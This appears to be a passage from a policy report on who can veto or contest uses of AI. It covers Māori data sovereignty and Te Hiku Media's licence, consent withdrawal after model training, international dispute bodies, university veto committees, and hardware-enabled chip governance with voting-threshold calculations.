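Figures from Colombia give a rough indication of how often refusals stop a project. The study counts about 156 consultations there between 1991 and 2012. One submission to the study reported that Indigenous peoples opposed three cases in ten, and another reported that 95 per cent of projects reached a favourable outcome. If both figures cover the same consultations, at least five in six of the opposed projects ended favourably. However, some of these projects may have changed enough to win over their opponents, and the study does not define "favourable".

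### Principles for Indigenous data

Two sets of principles apply these ideas to data. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) in 2019. The network meant them to complement existing guidance that encourages researchers to make data easy to find and reuse. That guidance does not require researchers to get a people's consent before publishing data about them.

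Canada's First Nations principles date from 1998 and cover ownership, control, access and possession. A community collectively owns information about itself, much as a person owns their personal information. It controls how others collect and use that information, and it can see it no matter who holds it. Possession means physical custody of the information.

Possession matters most in practice. A community that holds the only copy of its recordings can refuse a request without going to court, but if the recordings are on a ministry's server, the community depends on the ministry to honour a refusal. An agency has to follow either set of principles only if a statute, contract or funding condition requires it.

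### How Te Hiku Media built its own models

Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, uses NVIDIA's technology. NVIDIA's blog post *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* describes how Te Hiku collected speech. Te Hiku wanted to transcribe Māori elders' speech, so it needed their voices and their support. It first explained its purpose to the elders and asked them to come to the station and read phrases aloud.

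Te Hiku needed more speech than the elders alone could provide, including speech from children and people learning Māori as a second language, so it ran a public campaign called Kōrero Māori. In ten days, more than 2,500 people signed up to read over 200,000 phrases. Because Te Hiku knew what each person was reading, it could use the recordings to train a model to match sounds with words.

Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026), a repost of a magazine article, reports that Te Hiku's speech-recognition system is 92 per cent accurate for te reo Māori, the Māori language, and 82 per cent for bilingual speech. Te Hiku also makes Rongo, an app for practising pronunciation.

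The government paid for some of this work without getting control of the data. Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak* describes Papa Reo, a seven-year national project that Te Hiku runs with money from the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment. The project aims to let smaller Indigenous communities build their own language tools and keep authority over their data. According to Mahelona's 2022 slides, *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*, money from a Māori claim over 4G radio spectrum also funded Te Hiku's speech-recognition research. That money made it easier for Te Hiku to refuse outside offers for its recordings.

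### What the licence can prevent

Te Hiku shares its tools under a Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori word for guardianship. Mahelona, who leads its technical work, says the licence aims to build Māori skills and return benefits to the community that provided the data. Kukutai (2024), a Māori scholar who studies data sovereignty, notes that the licence for Te Hiku's programming interface forbids surveillance, tracking and building Māori corpora, collections of language that a developer could use for training. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, reports that the licence covers all of Te Hiku's partnerships with outside organisations.

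The licence works best when Te Hiku also has technical control. The table shows how the sources of veto from the first section apply to four possible uses of Māori speech.

| Use | What Te Hiku can do |
|---|---|
| A customer uses the programming interface for surveillance | Cut off access and claim a breach of the licence |
| A partner passes recordings to another company | Claim a breach, though it may never recover every copy |
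| A developer collects Māori broadcasts from the open web | Object, and sue if it owns the copyright and the relevant law has no exception |
| A developer pays other Māori speakers to make new recordings | Nothing under the licence |

The third case has already caused a dispute. OpenAI trained Whisper, a speech-recognition model released in 2022, on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, including audio in Māori. In an article listed on its page *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License*, Te Hiku called the model a case study in colonisation. OpenAI had not obtained the recordings from Te Hiku under the licence, so Te Hiku could not use the licence to stop it. OpenAI also published Whisper's weights, so it cannot recall the model.

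Te Hiku's refusal can still affect a developer that wants good Māori speech data. Like the Dutch news publishers, Te Hiku has the most bargaining power over material that developers can't find elsewhere. A developer that relies on the open web may get less accurate transcripts and fewer elders' voices, but it can still release a product.

The licence also leaves Te Hiku to judge what benefits Māori. OpenAI likewise interprets its own red lines, but Te Hiku is closer to the people concerned and sought its elders' support before it began. *Te Reo Irirangi o Te Hiku o Te Ika*, a journal article titled with the broadcaster's Māori name, treats Māori authority as a way of life rather than a set of legal clauses. On that view, people's trust in Te Hiku matters more than the licence's wording, though a court enforcing the licence against a foreign company would still have to rely on that wording.

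### The claim against the Pacific trade agreement

Māori who object to the New Zealand government's own decisions can turn to the Waitangi Tribunal. It investigates claims that the government, known as the Crown, has breached the Treaty of Waitangi, an 1840 agreement between the British Crown and Māori chiefs. The Tribunal can usually only make recommendations. In 1986, for example, it accepted that the Māori language was a taonga, or treasure, which the Crown had to protect. According to Mahelona, the Crown implemented the Tribunal's five recommendations to varying degrees.

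The Wai 2522 claim began in 2016 and concerned the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement that 11 countries signed in revised form in 2018. The claimants and the Crown settled their disputes over secrecy and consultation through mediation. The remaining issue was the e-commerce chapter, which limits a government's power to restrict the flow of data abroad, require companies to store data locally, or demand the source code of mass-market software as a condition of sale.

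The claimants feared that these rules would leave Māori data in countries where Māori had no authority over it. They also worried that if New Zealand later wanted to require Māori approval before a company could send certain data abroad, another country might argue that this breached the agreement. The Crown relied on the agreement's exceptions and exclusions to protect Māori interests.

In November 2021 the Waitangi Tribunal (2021) found that this protection was inadequate, that the risks were significant, and that the Crown had breached the Treaty principles of partnership and active protection. It considered mātauranga Māori, or Māori knowledge, too central to Māori identity for the Crown to weigh it like any other trade interest. The Tribunal held that the Crown should not decide the matter alone, and that Māori could not resolve it alone either. It called for them to negotiate but did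 not say what should happen if they failed to agree.

The claimants had asked the Tribunal to recommend suspending further e-commerce negotiations until New Zealand had proper protections. The Tribunal made no recommendations, mainly because the Crown had changed its approach during the inquiry. The Crown had accepted advice to review its digital trade policy and to avoid fixed negotiating positions in the meantime. Te Taumata, a Māori advisory group, and Ngā Toki Whakarururanga, a Māori body that came out of the mediation, were taking part in the review.

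These bodies gave Māori earlier access to trade officials, but the e-commerce chapter stayed in force. When New Zealand announced a trade agreement with Britain a few months later, Moana Maniapoto of Ngā Toki Whakarururanga gave officials credit for trying but complained that its Māori chapter had "no teeth", Scoop reported. The group also objected to the agreement's rules on digital trade. The group's *Mātauranga Māori, Data and Digital Trade* argues that New Zealand still lacks effective systems of Māori data governance. The Tribunal's restraint probably preserved good relations with the Crown, but the Crown did not have to change the agreement even though the claimants had proved a breach.

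### Police and border data in 2026

Several disputes in 2026 concerned biometric data, such as fingerprints and facial measurements, which software can use to identify people. In February, Waatea News' *Proposed US Access to Kiwi Biometric Data Sparks Privacy and Sovereignty Concerns* (2026) reported that the New Zealand government was considering giving the United States access to New Zealanders' biometric data under a border security partnership. Continued visa-free travel to the United States might depend on it.

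Te Kāhui Raraunga, which works on data for a national forum of iwi (tribal) leaders, asked for "culturally grounded models of protection and care" for Māori data, according to 1News' *Fears for Māori DNA in border control requests for personal data* (2026). A critic in the same report warned that police files could reproduce past racism and expose people the police had cleared and victims of abuse. No Māori body is publicly known to have won a right to refuse the data transfer. Even if one had, New Zealand would have to weigh a refusal against losing visa-free travel, under a condition set by a government that has no obligations under the Treaty of Waitangi.

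The government also proposed broader powers for the police to collect, use and keep photographs, videos and voice recordings. Mana Mokopuna's *Submission on the Policing Amendment Bill 2026* (2026) opposes those powers as inconsistent with the Treaty and the UN children's rights convention, and warns of disproportionate effects on Māori children. Mana Mokopuna is the Children's Commissioner, a state office, so Māori had an ally in the public sector, but its submission does not bind parliament. After the May budget funded police biometrics, Waatea News' *Privacy Alarm Raised Over Police Biometric Surveillance Funding In Budget 2026* (2026) noted earlier findings that the police had collected and kept photographs unlawfully.

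Māori data specialists had earlier accused the government of ignoring them as it extended a facial recognition system to the benefits ministry and the driver-licence photo database (Pennington, 2022, *Māori data specialists not consulted on facial recognition technology*). They have since made some progress in general privacy rules. A biometric privacy code that took effect in November 2025 requires organisations to consider cultural effects on Māori when judging whether biometric processing is proportionate, though organisations can still go ahead after doing so.

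Facial recognition also has benefits. Te Waha Nui's *Māori concern over data privacy puts spotlight on Privacy Commissioner* cites a review of a supermarket trial which found that the technology had prevented 100 serious harm incidents, a 16 per cent reduction. Māori shoppers and staff may be among the people it protected. The result does not show how the system's errors were distributed, and it is weak evidence about police use, where a mistake can lead to an arrest.

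### Who speaks for a people

Under the Declaration, Indigenous peoples choose their own representatives (Article 18) and decide who belongs to their institutions (Article 33). The UN Expert Mechanism treats consent as a collective right that no individual member can exercise alone. It also acknowledges that legitimate representatives can be hard to identify, particularly where colonial governments broke up a people's institutions or its members have moved to cities.

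A Māori voice model shows one way to choose which groups to consult. Te Taka Keegan, a computer scientist at the University of Waikato, decided not to release the model publicly. Telkom University reports that he is discussing its guardianship with Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa, the three iwi of Katipa, the woman whose voice the model uses. Her ancestry identifies a manageable number of groups, but this method would be much harder to apply to a national chatbot trained on data from thousands of speakers.

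For a national system, the government might seek consent from the iwi leaders' forum, but many Māori live in cities far from their iwi and may have little say in its leaders' decisions. Officials may also be tempted to consult whichever body is most likely to agree. On trade, they already deal with two Māori bodies, Te Taumata and Ngā Toki Whakarururanga. If these two disagreed about a digital trade rule, the government could not honestly present one body's consent as the consent of Māori.

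### When members disagree

The UN study recommends that Indigenous peoples settle internal disagreements through their own laws and institutions, and that the record of an agreement include dissenting and conditional views. This prevents a ministry from exploiting a split, but it doesn't guarantee that a minority will be treated fairly. Leaders could consent to a system that harms the poorer members of their community, or refuse one that many of them want. The Declaration therefore calls for particular attention to women, young people, elders and people with disabilities.

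Māori leaders responded differently when the hardware chain Bunnings introduced facial recognition. In Te Ao Māori News' *Maori leaders question Bunnings facial recognition rollout* (2026), one leader, Kopua, argued that Māori would have to adapt to a changing world. He said border cameras already photograph him when he travels, and he could not come home if he did not agree to that. His example also raises doubts about whether such agreement is freely given. Bunnings hired the Māori digital expert Karaitiana Taiuru to help guard against bias, but his advice could not establish that Māori as a whole consented.

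The number of groups that must agree affects the result, as in Tsebelis's account of veto players. If each of three iwi could block the release of a model of a speaker's voice, one could keep it private against the wishes of the other two. Majority voting would avoid deadlock but might allow the model's release over the objection of the speaker's closest relatives. The iwi would do better to agree on the rule before they know which of them will be in the minority.

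### Withdrawing consent after training

Under the UN study, consent is "ongoing", with agreed points for review and renewal. The study also cites business guidance under which Indigenous peoples may sometimes revoke consent. A government can stop a mining project halfway, though the damage already done remains. Revoking consent after a model has been trained presents a different difficulty, because the data has already been used. Website owners who opt out only after a model such as Apertus is finished face the same problem.

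The 2,500 people who joined Te Hiku's campaign provided more than 300 hours of speech, an average of about seven minutes each. If one of them withdrew her consent, Te Hiku could delete her recordings, but their influence would remain in the model, spread across its weights together with everyone else's. Te Hiku could retrain the model without her recordings. The new model would be about as accurate, but retraining would cost nearly as much as the original training. If an iwi withdrew a third of the recordings, the new model might be noticeably worse for everyone. Researchers have developed "unlearning" methods that try to remove data's influence without full retraining, but it is hard to verify that nothing remains.

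Tran notes that formal consent may give people little influence over how developers later use a model. A contract could give them more by requiring the developer to document which recordings went into each version, leave withdrawn recordings out of the next one, and retire the old version by a fixed date. Speakers would then know how long a withdrawal would take before they agreed to take part.

Such a contract is fully effective only until someone publishes the model's weights. The UN study requires separate consent to each relevant aspect of a project, so a community's consent to let a developer train a model on its speech does not cover publishing that model.

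## Proposed procedures and existing bodies for settling disputes

When a developer, a government and a community cannot settle a dispute over an AI system, they may need an outside body to decide it or help them agree. Two international arrangements partly meet this need. The Council of Europe's AI convention was not yet in force in late October 2026, and the OECD's National Contact Points can mediate complaints against companies but cannot compel anyone to comply. Researchers have proposed stronger procedures, including university committees that could block military uses of research, and AI chips that accept new rules only if enough governments approve them.

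### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. Under Article 14, governments must provide accessible and effective remedies for people whose human rights an AI system violates. These people should get enough information to contest a decision and be able to complain to an authority in their own country. Each government appoints that authority, and the convention creates no international court for individuals.

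If governments disagree about what the convention means, Article 29 requires them to negotiate or use another peaceful method of their choice. They can take the matter to the Conference of the Parties, a meeting of the governments that have joined. The Conference could interpret the convention and monitor how governments apply it. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) points out that it would not be a court and could not impose sanctions. A government that ignored it would risk only criticism.

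The convention excludes national defence entirely, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security, so it would not have helped to settle the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Governments can also choose how to deal with private companies. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Norway will apply the main principles to companies directly, while Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures". The EU will rely mainly on its AI Act.

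The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories to the convention in June, including the United States, Britain and Japan, but only the EU had ratified it by late October. The convention needs five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so at least four more parties must ratify, including three members. The convention takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the fifth ratification. If the fifth came on 10 March 2027, for example, the convention would take effect on 1 July.

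Signatories already have a legal duty not to act to defeat the treaty's purpose. But Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer whose analysis Portfolio describes, calls the convention "expressive hard law". It has the form of a binding treaty, and governments improve their reputations by signing it, but its institutions have not started work. A treaty with stricter duties might have attracted fewer signatories.

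### National Contact Points

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has guidelines on how multinational companies should respect human rights and treat workers and consumers. About 50 governments have adopted them, and each must run a National Contact Point to handle complaints. The government chooses the staff, often from a ministry. A trade union, campaign group or affected community can complain without showing that the company broke a law.

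The contact point first decides whether the complaint deserves further examination. If it does, the contact point offers mediation, which either side can refuse. It then publishes a statement with any agreement or recommendations. Some contact points also judge whether the company followed the guidelines, but none can award damages or take a product off the market.

A 2013 case concerned surveillance software, though not AI. Privacy International and other groups complained to the British contact point about Gamma International, alleging that Bahrain had used the company's spyware against activists. After about two years, the contact point concluded that Gamma lacked the human rights policy and checks that the guidelines call for. It could not confirm that Gamma had supplied Bahrain, and it only had the authority to recommend improvements.

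If a dispute arises in a country that has not adopted the guidelines, the complaint normally goes to the contact point in the company's home country. A complaint about a version of ChatGPT made for such a country could therefore reach the US State Department, which runs the American contact point. Even if OpenAI agreed to mediation, the foreign government would not have to attend, because the guidelines apply to companies. Mediation is still cheaper than a lawsuit, and a company may agree to changes that no court could order.

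### A protected veto for research institutions

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving universities and other research institutions a stronger power. A committee could stop an institution from licensing or transferring its work for uses such as mass surveillance of a minority, or autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. The researchers argue that ethics reviews now identify such risks but give nobody the authority to act on them. A university that turns down military money may lose it to a less cautious competitor.

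In a simple model of the problem, six organisations share responsibility equally and coordination between them can break down at five points. If coordination holds at each point with a probability of 0.95, the share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is 0.95⁵ ÷ 6, or about 13 per cent. With a veto, the model sets this share at 100 per cent by assumption, so it helps to explain the argument but is not evidence that real vetoes would work.

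In the sample charter for a university, the committee has three faculty researchers, two ethics or policy experts, two community representatives and a lawyer. Any committee member, faculty member or outside community representative can start a case. The committee has 30 days to decide, and a veto requires votes from five of the eight members. Researchers can appeal to a separate board, which can reverse the decision for errors of fact or procedure. The committee reviews every veto each year.

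Elsewhere in the proposal, Sahoo and colleagues want affected populations to hold veto authority directly, but under this charter those populations' two representatives would need three more votes for a veto. The three faculty members could block one if one other member joined them. The charter does not specify who appoints the committee. The researchers suggest elsewhere that research communities could elect members, or that institutions could appoint them through a transparent process, but neither method would let the people under surveillance choose their own representatives.

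The proposal draws on three older systems of control, which support it to different degrees.

| Older system | Who can refuse | What carries over to AI | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear controls | Inspectors can decline to certify a state; the UN Security Council decides on sanctions | Inspection and records of who holds what | Uranium is scarce and hard to move secretly, but a model's weights are easy to copy |
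| Ethics boards for medical research | The board, before a study begins | A binding decision by a mixed committee | Boards protect the participants in a study, not people harmed by later uses |
| Export rules | The government | Licences that restrict who receives a technology and why | The government that grants licences may itself want the military use |

Medical ethics boards are the closest parallel, because researchers in the United States cannot begin a covered study without their approval. The nuclear example is weaker than it first appears, because Sahoo and colleagues attribute part of its success to automatic consequences, but each permanent member of the Security Council can veto sanctions. The number of nuclear-armed states has risen from five to nine since the non-proliferation treaty took effect, which the researchers still count as partial success because earlier models had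 predicted 20 to 30 or more by the 1980s. Export rules show that governments can restrict the spread of a technology, as Commerce did with Fable 5, but such rules give a university no power over its own government.

If a company breached the licence, the university could sue it, and a funding agency could stop its grants. Neither remedy would work well against a government that already had the technology or could develop it in its own laboratories.

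A government might also pressure a committee with this power to censor research that exposed official wrongdoing. Sahoo and colleagues answer that narrow grounds for a veto, public decisions and appeals would limit the danger, and that the alternative is to leave military use almost unchecked. They also exclude publication from the veto, although one of their sample grant conditions requires committee review before publication. Publishing a model's weights is a way of transferring the model, so the proposal would need a separate rule for weights. Otherwise, the exception for publication would let researchers release the systems the committee was meant to stop.

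### Conditions for challenging a decision

Developers can be restrained by challenges from outsiders as well as by a single committee. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) examines what outsiders need in order to challenge decisions, mostly those of AI companies. It identifies three conditions: people must be able to organise, power must be divided, and information must come from sources the company does not control.

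Most existing appeal procedures are designed for individuals, but many people lack the time or money to use them. Cohen and Suzor therefore want groups to have formal ways to take part at every stage, from writing rules to enforcing them. Groups should qualify under objective criteria rather than by a company's invitation. One option is a data cooperative, which would negotiate with developers over the use of its members' data. If the cooperative declined to enforce a contract, members could bring a claim themselves.

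The case for dividing power draws on OpenAI's crisis of November 2023. The non-profit board dismissed Altman, but he returned after investors applied pressure and staff threatened to resign. The board never gave clear and specific reasons, so its decision looked arbitrary to outsiders. Cohen and Suzor argue that a body that can veto or dismiss has little formal incentive to explain itself. They prefer several partly independent checks, such as auditors, safety staff with a legal duty to report problems, and government customers that enforce contract terms. Laws could protect these people from dismissal, and shareholders or independent committees could appoint them.

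Job protection matters because companies have often ignored or abolished their own advisers. Members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes tasers and other police equipment, resigned in 2022 after the company failed to consult them on a plan for taser-equipped drones in schools. Google dismantled its AI ethics board after employees objected to some of its members. Cohen and Suzor also recommend changing auditors periodically and barring them from selling other services to the companies they audit.

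The proposed sources of independent information are published audits, public databases of incidents and a right to request documents from companies. Companies could withhold some material as confidential, but they would not make the final decision on what to withhold. Random audits could check how companies handled requests.

Cohen and Suzor describe conditions for settling disputes but do not propose a tribunal, so the remedy depends on where a dispute is taken. A court might enforce a contract or declare a use unlawful, while an auditor might only publish a finding. They cite Robodebt as a case in which complaints, media coverage, lawsuits and official inquiries together exposed an error by the Australian government. A government can still ignore an audit for years, as Australia's did with tribunal rulings, unless a court or parliament makes it act.

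More channels also give well-funded companies more places to lobby and cause delay. Cohen and Suzor reply that coordinated groups will influence the process anyway, and that formal recognition makes their influence easier to see. That is a good reason to regulate lobbying openly, but a benefit claimant would still lack the resources of a large company, and public funding would help more with that.

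### Whether the provider or the deployer decides

Dividing power among several parties leaves open which one should decide when two of them disagree. Wang would let the provider (the company that supplies the model) decide whether to release dangerous capabilities, and let the deployer decide on individual actions. When an action involves both a dangerous capability and serious local consequences, both parties would have to agree, so each would have a veto.

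Suppose a hospital wants to let a model grant a contractor emergency access to patient records. The provider knows whether the model is easy to manipulate, while the hospital knows who may authorise an exception and when it should expire. Wang's rule would let the hospital decide, but if the model could also break into other organisations' systems, the provider could withhold that capability.

Providers have a serious argument for a larger role, because they may know about hidden failures that deployers cannot detect. Wang replies that providers should disclose these failures and offer graded access, without taking over every decision. That reply is convincing only if providers disclose enough, and Wang cites evidence that they are disclosing less, with developers' average score on a transparency index falling from 58 to 40 in 2025.

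In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic's doubts about its model's reliability in autonomous weapons would give the provider a say under Wang's rule, but the Pentagon saw each operation as a decision for the military. The rule does not specify who classifies a disputed case, and whoever does so may thereby settle the dispute.

Under Wang's control scheme, the provider and the deployer choose their own decision-makers. The scheme does not provide for an independent appointing body or a complaints procedure for the people affected. It would keep a record of who approved an action and on what grounds, which could help a claimant in court. But if the deployer is a government and ignores the provider or the claimant, nobody in the scheme can overrule it.

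### Chips that require several approvals

Governments could also build a veto into AI hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips with a secure processor that checks whether a computation follows agreed rules. The processor might, for example, block the training of a very large model unless the model had passed safety tests. The chips would accept new rules only if the parties that must approve them had signed them with secret digital keys.

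The approvers would probably be major states or blocs, and each would choose its own officials. A group of smaller states might share one key. In the basic design every approver must sign, but Aarne and Petrie also consider voting rules that need fewer signatures.

Suppose five approvers each independently agree to nine in ten proposed changes. The chance that all five agree to a change is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. If only four must agree, changes that exactly one approver refuses also pass, which adds 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or 33 percentage points. If only three must agree, changes that exactly two refuse also pass, which adds 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1², or another 7 points.

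| Signatures needed | Changes that pass if approvers are independent | Changes that pass if they vote in blocs of three and two | Approvers needed to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five of five | 59% | 81% | One |
| Four of five | 92% | 81% | Two |
| Three of five | 99% | 90% | Three |

If all five states must approve a rule, any one of them can block a rule aimed at its chips or models. It can also block a safety rule that the other four want, so the state most willing to take risks sets the limit for everyone. If only four must approve, blocking a rule takes two states, and if only three must approve, a majority can impose a rule on two unwilling states.

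Real approvers would not decide independently, because they would read the same safety reports, follow their allies and trade concessions. The third column of the table assumes that three approvers vote as one bloc and the other two as another, and that each bloc approves nine changes in ten. Unanimity then passes more changes than with independent voting, while the other two rules pass fewer. When three signatures are enough, the larger bloc alone decides every change. Approvers might also disagree most often on the most important changes, so a high overall pass rate could hide deadlock on those changes.

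### What happens when approvers cannot agree

Under Aarne and Petrie's proposal, rules would expire, perhaps after three months, so that chip owners had to install the latest version. Failure to agree on an update could then lock every chip, whereas in Tsebelis's model disagreement preserves the status quo. If each of four updates in a year independently had a 59 per cent chance of unanimous approval, the chance that all four passed would be 12 per cent. A state could extract concessions by threatening to cause a lockout.

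Aarne and Petrie therefore let a smaller number of approvers, such as a majority, extend the current rules. If one signature were enough, a state could cheat by agreeing to stricter rules in public and secretly extending the old ones for its own chips. Requiring more signatures makes this harder, as does checking which version each chip is running.

The fallback is a permanent set of baseline rules that chips return to if the current rules expire. It would always allow small-scale computing, so the approvers could not censor small models everywhere. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights. They warn that it would be very hard to build into early versions, and that major states would probably not accept losing large-scale research indefinitely.

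Only an approver can veto a rule change. The design includes no appeal for users, so a company or community would have to persuade an approver to act on its behalf. The main remedy is for chips to block forbidden computations automatically. But chips often cannot detect how someone will use a result, and they could not easily detect whether a government chatbot was politically biased.

A state could still ignore the rules by tampering with its chips or making unrestricted ones. The most dangerous case is a state that secretly disables the controls on its own chips and then vetoes every update that would close the gap, leaving everyone else bound by the old rules. Aarne and Petrie propose inspections, supervised factories and using intelligence agencies to look for hidden data centres. They think an agreement in which chips only report what they are doing may be more stable, because other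 states could abandon the limits as soon as they caught a violation.

In one model of an AI agreement between states, whether they would cooperate depends heavily on how much they want to win an AI race. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to a state. Breaking it first is worth the value of winning the race, multiplied by the chance of winning and by the chance of avoiding catastrophe. If winning is worth 1.5 and the first state to cheat has a 75 per cent chance of success, the agreement holds only if the risk of catastrophe exceeds about 11 per cent. If winning is worth 2, the risk must exceed about 33 per cent. A government that thought the risk was lower would have a reason to cheat, even if it had helped to write the rules.
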